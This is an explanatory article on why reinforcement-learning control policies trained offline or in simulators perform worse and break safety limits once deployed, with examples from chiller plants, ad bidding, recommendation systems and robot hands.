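# When a policy trained offline starts acting for real: performance drops, safety violations and ways to limit them

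## From offline training to live control

A control policy is a rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does next. The rule is usually a neural network, and engineers often train it by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a policy so that it collects more of a numerical reward. Trial and error on a working plant or a moving car is slow and sometimes dangerous, so much of the training happens offline, on logged data or in a simulator, without acting on the real system. The deployment onset is the first period in which the policy's actions have real effects. Policies can perform worse in this period than engineers predicted from tests.

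### A chiller plant as a decision problem

Many large buildings cool their rooms with chilled water. A chiller, essentially a very large refrigerator, takes heat out of the water, and a second water loop carries that heat to a cooling tower, where evaporation releases it to the outside air. Operators control the plant through setpoints, which *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes as target values for temperatures, pressures and flow rates. A simple low-level controller adjusts a compressor or a pump until the sensor reading matches its setpoint. In most plants, hand-written rules determine the setpoints and how many chillers run.

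Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, gave most of these choices to a learned policy in two commercial facilities. The state consists of 50 sensor readings, refreshed every five minutes, and the action consists of 12 values, covering setpoints and on/off commands. The reward is the negative of the energy the plant uses in the five-minute step.

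A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was a good one. Switching off a chiller saves power at once, but the water warms up and the plant may need extra power an hour later. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Instead of discounting, Luo and colleagues used average power over a fixed look-ahead period, partly because facility managers find a fixed horizon easier to understand.

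The return is not yet known when the policy chooses an action, so most methods learn to estimate it. The learned estimate is called a critic, or Q-function. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. An actor is a policy with its own network, which outputs an action directly. Training shifts the actor towards actions with high critic estimates.

Some systems have a critic and no actor. The chiller plant had 59 limits on the actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings, and Luo and colleagues judged it too difficult to build an actor whose outputs would satisfy them all. Their policy instead combines the critic with a search. At each step, the program generates up to 100,000 candidate actions. It discards any that break a limit on the actions, then any that the critic predicts will break a limit on the readings, and normally picks the remaining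 one with the lowest predicted energy use.

### What offline training has to work with

The obvious source of training data is the building's own log. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of it, all produced by a deterministic rule-based controller, and many of the recorded actions never changed. Such a log covers a wide range of weather but very few of the actions a new policy might take.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use a log. It trains a network by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state, and needs no reward. It aims only to match the controller that produced the log. Murphy points out another weakness. The clone's actions affect which states come next, so a policy with small errors on the recorded states can make large ones when it runs.

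Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards and can in principle improve on the old controller. The term is stricter than "off-policy" because an offline method collects no new data while it trains. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that off-policy methods can learn from actions another policy took, but often keep collecting new data during training.

That restriction makes the critic unreliable for actions outside the log. If every logged chilled-water setpoint lies between 42 and 45°F, the critic will still produce a value for 50°F, but that value is a guess. Some guesses will be too high, and training steers the policy towards those actions because it favours whatever the critic rates highest. If the critic overrated 50°F during training on a live plant, the policy would try it, the result would be worse than predicted, and the next update would correct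 the estimate. Offline training can't test the setpoint, so the error remains.

The usual answer is a pessimistic critic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic to minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

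$$\text{with}\quad y=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[\hat Q(s',a')].$$

Here 𝒟 is the log, s′ is the state that followed, and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. π is the policy under training, π̂_β is the mix of actions in the log for each state, and Q̂ is the critic from the previous round. The final term of the loss is ordinary critic training, which pulls each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The part multiplied by α adds pessimism by pushing down the estimates for actions that the new policy would take and pushing up those for actions in the log. The two pushes cancel where the new policy acts just as the old controller did, so the penalty applies to departures from the log.

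Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough α keeps the critic's average estimate over the policy's own actions at or below the policy's true value in the recorded states. The estimate for a single action can still be too high. The proof also assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in every recorded state, but a deterministic building controller always takes the same action in a given state. The method does not stop the policy from reaching unfamiliar states once it runs.

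Luo and colleagues introduced pessimism differently, by training several copies of the critic and lowering the estimated value of each candidate action in proportion to how much the copies disagreed. They treated disagreement as a sign of sparse data.

In a simulator, a policy can try any action without overheating real equipment. Simulators also provide data faster than a real plant, which yields only about 300 samples a day if it reports every five minutes. Chervonyi and colleagues built their simulator from physical equations for chillers, towers and pumps, with coefficients fitted to measurements from a real facility. They embedded these equations in commercial software that computes how water moves through the pipes. For example, the simulator models a fan's power as a constant times the cube of its speed. The chiller equations assume steady running and ignore heat losses. The predicted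 chiller power followed the trend of the real measurements, but matching them precisely required further tuning of the coefficients.

Even a well-tuned simulator represents the plant as it was on the day of the measurements. Luo and colleagues note that mineral scale and dirt reduce a chiller's efficiency over months and years. Cleaning the chiller raises it again at once. The reality gap is the sum of all such differences between a simulator and the physical system.

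### Frozen, learning or replaced

Once a policy controls a live system, its developers can keep it fixed, let it continue learning, or periodically retrain and replace it. The problems they are likely to face early on depend heavily on this choice.

Most deployed systems use a frozen policy, according to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), who argue against the practice in *Position*. Their examples include AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, the magnetic chambers used in fusion research. A frozen policy has the advantage of being the same network that developers tested, but any mismatch between the simulator and the real system persists. If the simulator understated how slowly a pump responds, the policy will mistime that pump whenever the same situation arises, until somebody intervenes.

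Online fine-tuning means further training on the experience that the policy gathers while acting. The ride-hailing company Lyft used this kind of live learning to match drivers with riders, and Behdin and colleagues report more than $30 million in additional annual revenue. A mismatch can shrink with experience, but the first update already produces an untested policy. Murphy notes that most policies trained by offline reinforcement learning get worse when online fine-tuning begins. Learning also requires some exploration, which means taking actions whose results are uncertain. On a real plant, these actions can use extra energy or reduce comfort.

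When a policy is retrained at intervals, its performance decays as conditions change, jumps when a new version arrives, and decays again. Each replacement also repeats the move from offline training to live control on a smaller scale, because the new version has no live record. In the chiller system, Luo and colleagues retrained the critic every day on data up to the day before, but at first they had too little useful data. The old controller's log was about ten times larger than the record of the new controller's own actions, but the settings in it varied so little that the critic could not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. One of their remedies was to discard the old log and train only on the new controller's data.

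The line between retraining and continual learning is blurred. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system, took 1.5 to 2 hours to go from one release, through data collection, to the next, and Behdin and colleagues class it as a continual learner. They accept that periodic retraining can also count if the system, rather than a person, triggers the update.

Behdin and colleagues also argue that freezing a policy carries safety risks, because the world changes and a fixed policy then either degrades or needs human intervention, which has risks of its own. They are replying to defenders of frozen policies, who say that engineers can test a fixed network exhaustively and catalogue its failures before anyone depends on it. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, the frozen policy fails as friction builds up, while a policy that keeps learning copes. Their argument is persuasive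 for long deployments where a trustworthy reward signal, such as an energy meter reading, remains available. It is much weaker for the first days of deployment, when conditions have changed little and having tested the exact network in control is most valuable.

### Lost reward and broken limits

"Doing worse" can mean two things, and they need separate counts. A performance drop is a fall in return below a stated baseline. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure it for policies that go through offline training and then online fine-tuning:

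$$\min_{0\le n\le N} J(\pi_n)\;-\;\max\big(J(\pi_0),\,J(\pi_{\mathcal D})\big)$$

J is the expected return, π₀ the policy at the end of offline training, πₙ the policy after n rounds of fine-tuning, and π_𝒟 the controller, or mix of controllers, that produced the log. The formula compares the worst policy during fine-tuning with the better of π₀ and π_𝒟. Suppose the old rules use 500 kWh in a typical hour, the pretrained policy uses 460, and the worst version during fine-tuning uses 540. The drop is 80 kWh, because the pretrained policy is the better starting point. Comparing only with the old rules would give 40 kWh. A frozen policy has only one version, so the natural baseline is the return that the offline tests predicted.

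A safety violation is an event or state that breaks a stated limit, such as water exceeding its maximum temperature or a chiller cycling on and off more than once in two hours. Luo and colleagues kept such limits separate from the reward because they found it very hard to get anyone to quantify the penalty for breaking them. They also reported energy savings separately from compliance with the limits.

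A performance drop and a safety violation can each occur without the other. A policy that lets the chilled water run too warm on a hot afternoon uses less energy, so its return rises even though it breaks a limit. A policy that runs two chillers at a light load, when one would use less power, keeps every room comfortable but gets a lower return.

Robotics benchmarks now score safety separately from task success. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which tests robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions, sorts every run into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. Unsafe success is common. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) examined 58 tasks on which at least three policies succeeded. On 26 of them, even the safest policy broke a limit in some of its successful runs, and on one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy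 did so. These figures depend on the benchmark's thresholds, such as 200 newtons for contact force. Across 76 pairings of a policy with a task suite, more successful policies tended to be safer, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

Violation counts can also mislead. *SafeStage* (2026) warns that a policy may score few violations because it rarely acts, or because it fails before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. The result also depends on the unit of measurement. *SafeManip* (2026) reports both the share of runs with at least one violation and the share of time steps that a robot spends in an unsafe state. On one task collection, the share of runs with a violation rose from 12% for single-action tasks to 60% for long ones, since longer runs allow more opportunities for violations. Limits can also be too tight. In the chiller plant, even the old controller broke some of them, and the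 engineers had to revise them.

A count of violations therefore needs a statement of exposure, the amount of live operation behind it, as does any use of the word "early". The facility manager in the chiller project expected the new policy to match the old rules "within a few weeks", and accounts of deployment often use phrases like "the first weeks", but these are imprecise. Three weeks at one decision every five minutes come to about 6,000 decisions, whereas Cursor Tab handled more than 400 million requests in a day. Three mild weeks in spring may also include no hot afternoons, so the plant would not yet have run under its hardest conditions. The deployment onset should be measured in steps, hours of operation and, for vehicles, miles.

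## Why tests on logged data overstate live performance

If a frozen policy scores lower live than it did on logged data, either the test score was too high or conditions have changed since the data was logged. Tests on logged data can be wrong in several ways, most of which overstate performance, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A cloned policy can pick the recorded action in 99.9% of held-out states and still perform much worse than the controller it copies. Those states all come from runs in which the old controller was in charge, so the test may miss states that the clone reaches through its own errors. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the run. If a clone errs with probability e per step on the old controller's states, it can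 lose on the order of T²e over T steps, rather than the Te that the test score suggests.

The square arises because one mistake can take the policy to a state unlike any in the log. The clone has no training for that state, so it may err again, and in the worst case it errs on every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T steps, a first mistake at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. Each has a probability of about e, so the expected loss is roughly

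$$eT+e(T-1)+\dots+e=\tfrac12\,e\,T(T+1).$$

If the error rate per step, e, is 0.001 on the test, the test score implies 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step run, while the worst case is about 5. For a 1,000-step run, the test score implies 1 mistake and the worst case is about 370 (the simple sum overcounts for runs this long).

The harm a clone's mistakes do depends largely on whether they can be undone. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a bound that can grow more slowly than T². The clone's extra cost is at most uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and e is the clone's error rate on the states it reaches itself. A cooling fan that runs too fast for five minutes has a small u, while a car that leaves the road has a large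 one. At worst, u is proportional to T, so the bound grows with T² again.

A clone's error rate in the states it reaches itself can be measured only by running it. Ross and colleagues therefore propose DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which lets the clone act. The expert then labels each state the clone reached with the action it should have taken, and the next clone trains on all the data so far. They tested this in a racing game on a track with no barriers. A clone trained only on a human driver's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With relabelling, at about 1,000 examples per round, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped from further away.

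On a real plant, this remedy requires an unfinished policy to run the equipment, and the first few versions make the most mistakes. The expert can limit the damage by keeping control for part of the time in early rounds, but the missing data still have to come from live operation.

### Actions that the critic overrates

Policies that maximise a learned critic favour unlogged actions that the critic overrates, as the chilled-water example showed. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the critic's misjudgement extrapolation error. Missing actions are one source of this error, but a log may also contain too few examples of a random outcome to estimate its probability accurately. Training also weights each situation by how often it occurs in the log, so the critic can fit poorly in situations that are rare there but common under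 the new policy.

These errors spread to logged actions because their training targets include the critic's estimate for the action the new policy would take next. An overestimate for an unlogged action therefore also inflates the estimates for the logged actions that lead to it.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents learned simultaneously with the same algorithm and data, but only one of them chose the actions. The other performed far worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million logged steps by a trained expert but still drifted towards actions the expert would not have taken. Its value estimates diverged while it failed at the task, so they would have badly misled anyone using them to predict live performance. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar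 pattern on Atari games, where the existing algorithms it tested did worse than the policy that had produced their data.

The remedy is to keep the policy near logged actions. Fujimoto and colleagues draw candidate actions from a generative model of the log and allow only small adjustments to them. The pessimistic critics described earlier penalise departures from the log. This still matters in industrial work. In *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhao, Huang and colleagues trained policies to set the bonuses that ByteDance pays app users for watching advertisements, supplementing the log with a learned model's predictions of user behaviour. When they removed the pessimism penalty from one such policy, its estimated effect on profit went from a 20.9% gain to a 2.3% loss.

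### The winner of a noisy comparison

Offline scores can mislead even if each score is unbiased. Suppose a team tests ten candidate policies, all with a true value of 100 points, and launches the one with the highest score. The test adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen policy scores about 107.7. Its live performance averages 100, and the 7.7-point drop is due entirely to selecting the highest score.

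The expected overstatement is 2.8 points with two candidates and 12.5 with a hundred. Every random seed, parameter setting and saved checkpoint that a team scores counts as a candidate. If some candidates really are better than others, the overstatement is usually smaller. Four times as much test data would halve both the noise and the overstatement. An easier fix is to score the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it.

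The calculation assumes independent errors, but candidates scored on the same log have some error in common. If the log happens to cover a week of unusually generous customers, all ten look better. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the selection effect halves to 3.8 points. In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) conclude that an A/B test can pick the wrong algorithm more often than an offline comparison does, because it gives each version to a different random group of live users, which makes the errors separate. This is a good reason to choose between candidates offline, but it doesn't make the winner's score a good forecast, since an error common to all ten still biases the score even though it doesn't change the ranking.

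### Rivals and other drivers respond

A log also records how everybody else behaved while the old policy was in charge. When a new bidding policy wins auctions that a rival used to win, the rival has money left over and may bid more in the next hour. When a driverless car leaves larger gaps, other drivers may start to cut in. A simple replay of the log contains neither reaction, because the rival's bids and the other cars' paths stay exactly as they were. (A robot simulator can get friction or delays wrong, but at least a table doesn't change its behaviour when the robot does.)

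This error tends to make the new policy look better than it is if the policy also trained on the replay, because that training rewards exploiting rivals who never respond. Collecting more data under the old policy doesn't help. Even a small live test can miss the effect, because rivals have little reason to adjust to a policy that places 1% of the bids, but much more reason once it places all of them.

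### Estimating a return from another policy's actions

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of a new policy from runs that a different policy produced. Its basic tool is importance weighting, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, write as

$$\hat\rho(\tau)=R(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here τ is one logged run, R(τ) is its return (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), π is the new policy and π_b is the policy that produced the log. Each fraction is the probability that π would take the logged action divided by the probability that π_b would. Runs that are more likely under π than under π_b therefore get more weight, and the weighted average over many runs is an unbiased estimate of π's expected return. The method needs no model of the plant, because the probabilities of the plant's responses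 to each action are the same under both policies and cancel.

The estimate needs a log with some randomness. If the old policy never takes an action that the new one would, the log has no record of what that action leads to. Thomas and colleagues show that the estimate is then too low on average. That errs on the side of safety, but it makes the estimate of little use with a log like the chiller plant's.

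The larger difficulty is that a run's weight is a product over all its steps. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by a coin toss, while the new one takes the first action 90% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. The weight still averages 1, but its mean square grows by a factor of 1.64 per step. The variance is about 11 after 5 steps and almost 20,000 after 20. Estimating the average weight to a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 1,100 runs of 5 steps, or 2 million runs of 20 steps.

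Thomas and colleagues met the same problem in a standard 20-step test in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The average weighted return over 100,000 runs was 0.191, but a single run's weighted return could in principle have reached about 2.5 billion. Standard formulas for a 95% lower confidence bound use that maximum, and one gave −5,831,000 for a quantity that can't fall below 0. The researchers therefore capped every weighted return at a threshold. Capping can't raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also valid for the original. They used a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold and the rest to calculate the bound, which was 0.154.

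An operator can use a bound like this to decide when to launch a new policy, putting it live only if its 95% lower bound exceeds the old policy's return. Thomas and colleagues tested this on a simulator of advertising choices, fitted to data from a large company's website. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per 20 decisions and the new one 0.086, an improvement of 12%. With 2 million logged runs, the bound was 0.077, just above the old policy's return, and with 5 million it was 0.0803. The website has hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so the wait is tolerable. A cooling plant whose runs each last a day would need more than 5,000 years to log 2 million, and each run would have 288 steps instead of 20.

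Some methods need less data, but they weaken the guarantee or rely on further estimates. Dividing by the sum of the weights reduces the variance but adds some bias, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* explains. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), which says the exact bounds need too much data for robotics, describes approximate ones based on resampling the logged runs. *CoinDICE* (2020) avoids the long product by estimating how the overall mix of states and actions differs between the log and the new policy.

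The selection effect also applies to gates. If ten bad candidates each face their own 95% gate, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes can reach 40%. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, instead applies the guarantee to the result of the whole search. The user sets a performance floor and an error probability, and the algorithm's chance of returning a policy below the floor is at most that probability. Neither guarantee covers rivals who respond to the policy, conditions that change after the log ends, or safety violations that barely affect the return.

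### Offline forecasts and live results

Most published comparisons of offline estimates with live results come from internet companies, which can easily randomise actions and run large A/B tests. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a particularly favourable case at Pinterest. The policy chooses how much weight the home feed gives to two kinds of engagement, one of which is users saving posts. Each request is a single decision, so the estimate doesn't require multiplying importance weights over many steps. Pinterest also randomised the action on up to 1.25% of requests. The offline estimate is the average outcome over held-out requests where the random action matched the one the new policy would have chosen.

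Zhao and colleagues had a harder problem, with sessions of up to 20 linked bonus offers. They trained a separate scoring model to predict the revenue and cost of each recorded request under a different bonus. They then used it to re-score the policy pairs from four completed live tests, each with more than 10 million devices per group.

| Live test | Measure | Offline estimate | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
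| ByteDance, test A | profit per user | +9.0% | +7.7% |
| ByteDance, test B | profit per user | −2.4% | −0.9% (not significant) |
| ByteDance, test C | profit per user | +8.2% | +8.0% |
| ByteDance, test D | profit per user | −8.6% | −6.6% |
| Pinterest, all users, setting 1 | saves | +2.77% | +2.26% |
| Pinterest, all users, setting 2 | saves | +1.46% | +1.35% |
| Pinterest, all users, setting 3 | saves | +0.31% | +0.66% |
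| Pinterest, least active users, setting 1 | saves | +4.87% | +1.70% |
| Pinterest, least active users, setting 2 | saves | +3.12% | −1.42% |
| Pinterest, least active users, setting 3 | saves | +0.70% | −2.44% |

The Pinterest estimates ranked the settings correctly, and the paper reports correlations above 0.9 for most comparisons, though each rests on only three points. But the estimates overstated the results for the two groups of less active users whose settings Pinterest varied. All twelve forecasts for those groups, covering both kinds of engagement, were too high. For the least active users, saves fell in two cases where the estimates predicted an increase. Selection probably contributed, because the team scored 25 settings on one week of held-out data and used the same scores to pick the most promising.

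The ByteDance scorer got the direction right in all four tests, even though it keeps the recorded requests fixed. In test D the new policy raised the number of bonus offers per user by 22%, a change that fixed requests can't represent. The scorer is much less reliable away from the logged actions. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only on bonuses from the middle of the range, its revenue error was 30% for bonuses in that middle section and 99% for those outside it. A more standard method, which fits a new critic to each policy under test, did worse at comparing the two policies from test D. On a common set of users it scored them within half a point of each other, while the live gap was 6.6%.

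*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) is less encouraging. It compares five offline benchmarks with live measures for 20 candidate models that each went through a full A/B test. One association between a benchmark and a live measure changed sign from the first phase of the project to the second, and the paper does not endorse any offline ranking. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) reports a live experiment at the retailer OTTO to find out which offline metrics track clicks, purchases and units sold.

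Offline scores seem good enough to discard poor candidates when the log contains deliberate randomness and the new policy stays close to it. They are much less reliable for predicting the size of a gain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes production systems that account for this by testing each new version on a small share of live traffic before a wider launch.

### Alibaba's bidding simulator

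A clear industrial example of an offline test failing comes from Alibaba, whose software bids on advertising slots for advertisers with fixed budgets. *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo and colleagues, 2022) compared ten policies in the company's simulator and in live A/B tests. The policy that ranked first in the simulator came ninth live, with a 2.5% loss. The live winner, with a 4.4% gain, had ranked seventh in the simulator. The rank correlation between simulator and live results works out at about −0.5. Ten policies are too few to show that the simulator was worse than chance, but its ranking was clearly no basis for choosing among them.

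Mou and colleagues identify two main causes. The simulator used data only from the final auction, so it left out the earlier stage in which the live system uses a rough calculation to choose about a hundred of roughly a million advertisers for that auction. It also kept market prices constant, whereas real prices depend on everyone's bids.

Improving the simulator had brought little benefit, so they collected data on the live system, with a rule to limit the cost. For most of an episode, the existing policy sets the bid as usual. For a stretch of ΔT consecutive steps, starting at step t₁, the exploration policy may choose any bid within a distance ξ of the existing policy's bid, where

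$$\xi\le\frac{\varepsilon_s}{L_Q\,\gamma^{t_1}\,\Delta T}.$$

ε_s is the loss in return that the company will accept, here 5%, and L_Q is a limit on how fast the return can change as the bid changes. Exploring for twice as many steps therefore halves the permitted distance. Within the band, the rule favours bids that the critic rates highly. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the auction, such as a cap on how quickly extra wins accumulate as the bid rises. It also covers only the expected total over an episode. That suits advertising, where one poor bid does no lasting harm, but it would not protect a machine that a single action can damage.

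In a live test with 1,300 advertisers, exploration reduced the value of the advertising they won by 1.83%, within the 5% limit. Ordinary random variation around the existing bids reduced it by 3.32%. Mou and colleagues then alternated between collecting data from 10,000 advertisers and retraining offline. Across four versions, the gain over the simulator-trained method rose from 3.20% to 3.75%.

Exploration may account for little of the improvement. The first version, which learned only from the existing policy's live logs, already had the 3.20% gain. Against the policy that was already running, the first version gained 3.21% and the three later versions gained between 0.47% and 0.95%. Results also varied with the random seed used in training. Across ten offline training runs with different seeds, each tested live, the gain over the simulator-trained method ranged from −0.53% to 3.01% and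 averaged 1.3%. The firmest conclusion is that real logs were a better training source than a simulator with fixed prices.

Later work on automated bidding still focuses on logged data. Four of the Alibaba researchers co-wrote a 2024 paper on AIGB, one of several recent methods that, according to Zhao and colleagues, model whole sequences of bids instead of choosing each bid by its estimated value. *PRO-Bid* (2026) cites another iterative training scheme and a generative bidder that adds a search step after training.

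## From simulator to physical robot

Alibaba's simulator misled its engineers because it left out part of the auction and kept prices fixed. A robot simulator usually contains the right objects, but its equations for how they move and touch are approximations. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's return in the simulator and its return on the real system:

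$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi)=\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|.$$

The effect of a reality gap depends on whether the policy relies on the property that the simulator gets wrong, so a small gap can do more damage than a large one. However wrong the colour of the simulated floor, a walking policy without a camera performs just the same. Training makes harmful reliance more likely, because a policy that maximises simulated return will exploit any simulator error that raises it, much as a policy trained on a log favours the actions its critic overrates.

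### How a small error becomes a fall or a collision

Contact between surfaces is a major source of error. Real materials deform under pressure and switch between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, simulators treat contact as a set of points or as stiff springs, with a simplified friction formula.

Suppose the simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8. A foot then grips as long as the sideways force on it stays below 0.8 times the downward force, and a walking policy may learn strides in which that ratio reaches 0.7. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.65, the foot slides at the peak of every stride. The simulator overstated the grip by less than a quarter, but the robot slips into a posture that never came up in training, responds badly to it, and may fall. Errors compound in the same way when cloned policies fail, but here the first error comes from the difference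 between simulated and real physics.

Real actuators also differ from simulated ones in strength and timing. A motor's torque depends on the battery voltage, which drops under heavy load, and simulators rarely model batteries. A legged robot may therefore lack torque when it needs it most, such as when it tries to catch itself after a stumble.

Delay has a similar effect. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 3 cm in 60 milliseconds. If the simulator leaves out a lag of that length, the hand can hit a cup that it should have stopped beside. A balancing robot with its mass 30 cm above the ground tips like an upside-down pendulum, and its lean can grow by a third during a 50-millisecond delay, so a correction sized for the earlier lean is too weak.

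A simulator can also give the policy an object's exact position, whereas a real robot usually has to estimate it from camera images. An error of 1 cm may not matter in open space, but it can make the robot's finger hit the side of a cup instead of reaching around it.

Objects and people behave in ways that simulators leave out. Most simulators treat objects as rigid and give simulated people preset movements or very simple reactions. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a policy can learn to drive straight at them. The robot also changes over time as its joints wear and loosen.

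### Robot hands: from 95% to 62%

In *UniBYD*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained policies for robot hands with two, three and five fingers. Training started from recordings of human hands and continued by trial and error in a simulator. On the tasks the team also tried on hardware, the policies succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulation. The real two-, three- and five-fingered hands succeeded in 26, 32 and 35 of 50 trials, an average of 62%.

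The most common failure, in 19% of the 150 trials, was a collision in which the hand knocked the object over or moved it before gripping it. The object slipped in 9% of trials, the arm or hand reached a joint limit in 7%, and something hit the table in 3%. These failures occurred even though a conventional motion planner started each trial by moving the hand to the same position relative to the object as in the simulator, before the learned policy took over.

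The tasks were easier than average, since simulated success across the whole benchmark was between 58% and 86%, depending on the type of hand and whether the task needed one hand or two. But selecting tasks that scored well in simulation by chance can't explain much of the drop, because Tian and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials per task, which gives a 95% success rate a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points. The physical figure is much less precise, since 93 successes in 150 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 54% to 70%.

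Simulators can also underestimate how often a policy succeeds on a real robot. *X2Real* (2026) compares simulated and real runs of a robot policy trained without simulated data. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96 across general tasks. Adding three tasks that need precision lowered the correlation to 0.84. In one of these, placing a pair of glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real attempts and none of the simulated ones. After a failed attempt in the simulator, the legs of the glasses could fold, and the policy couldn't place folded glasses. A high correlation on general tasks is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is accurate for tasks in which a first mistake is hard to undo.

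### Success rates transfer better than violation rates

According to *SafeManip*, simulation benchmarks and transfer studies mostly check whether the robot reaches its goal, and ignore whether it does so safely. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both by running three policies on two tasks, in a simulator and on a physical robot arm. In the Clutter task, the arm has to take an object out of crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In a shortened Cabinet task, it has to open a drawer without knocking over objects in the way.

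Each policy ran in a familiar scene and in changed scenes, where the target object had a new colour or the objects had moved. The three policies, two tasks and two kinds of scene make twelve combinations, each with 30 simulated and 30 physical runs. Across these combinations, the correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for success and 0.09 for violations. The table adds up the counts for the three policies, so each row except the last covers 90 simulated and 90 physical runs. A run can count as both a success and a violation.

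| Task and scene | Simulated successes | Physical successes | Simulated violations | Physical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar | 57 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 41 | 49 | 0 | 53 |
| Cabinet, familiar | 23 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Cabinet, changed | 10 | 10 | 19 | 37 |
| All 360 runs | 131 | 134 | 46 | 123 |

The total number of successes was almost the same in simulation and on the physical robot, but the physical robot had nearly three times as many violations. Of the 77 additional violations, 71 came from the changed scenes. In the changed Clutter scenes, for example, the strongest policy succeeded in 27 of 30 physical runs, against 18 of 30 simulated ones. But 14 of those 27 successful runs broke a safety rule, while the simulator had recorded no violations.

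Part of the difference may come from how the runs were scored and set up. A program checked the simulated runs against formal rules, while a human operator judged the physical ones, and the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. Still, the simulator recorded no Clutter violations in the full benchmark's 3,300 runs of fine-tuned policies, so it may well be missing some way real tableware falls over.

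Twelve cells are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.97 for success and from −0.51 to 0.63 for violations. These intervals are too narrow because they assume the cells are independent, although the same policies and scenes recur across them. Leaving out the cell with the most violations in both settings changes the violation correlation from 0.09 to −0.20. The violation correlation is also 0.79 across the six familiar cells and −0.80 across the six changed ones. Nobody planned that split in advance, so the difference needs testing in a larger experiment before it counts as a finding.

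Low violation rates make the problem worse, and would even with a perfect simulator. Suppose one policy breaks a limit in 2% of runs and another in 5%. In 30 runs each, the safer policy has about a 40% chance of recording at least as many violations as the other. In ManiGuard, half of the simulated cells have no violations, so they give no basis for ranking the policies. In the other half, chance alone would produce about two-thirds of the variance between cells.

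The experiment therefore can't establish that simulated and physical violation rates are unrelated, but it gives much firmer evidence that a simulated rate can be far too low. Zero violations in 180 simulated runs support a 95% upper bound of 1.7% on the simulator's violation rate, while the rate on the physical robot was 32%.

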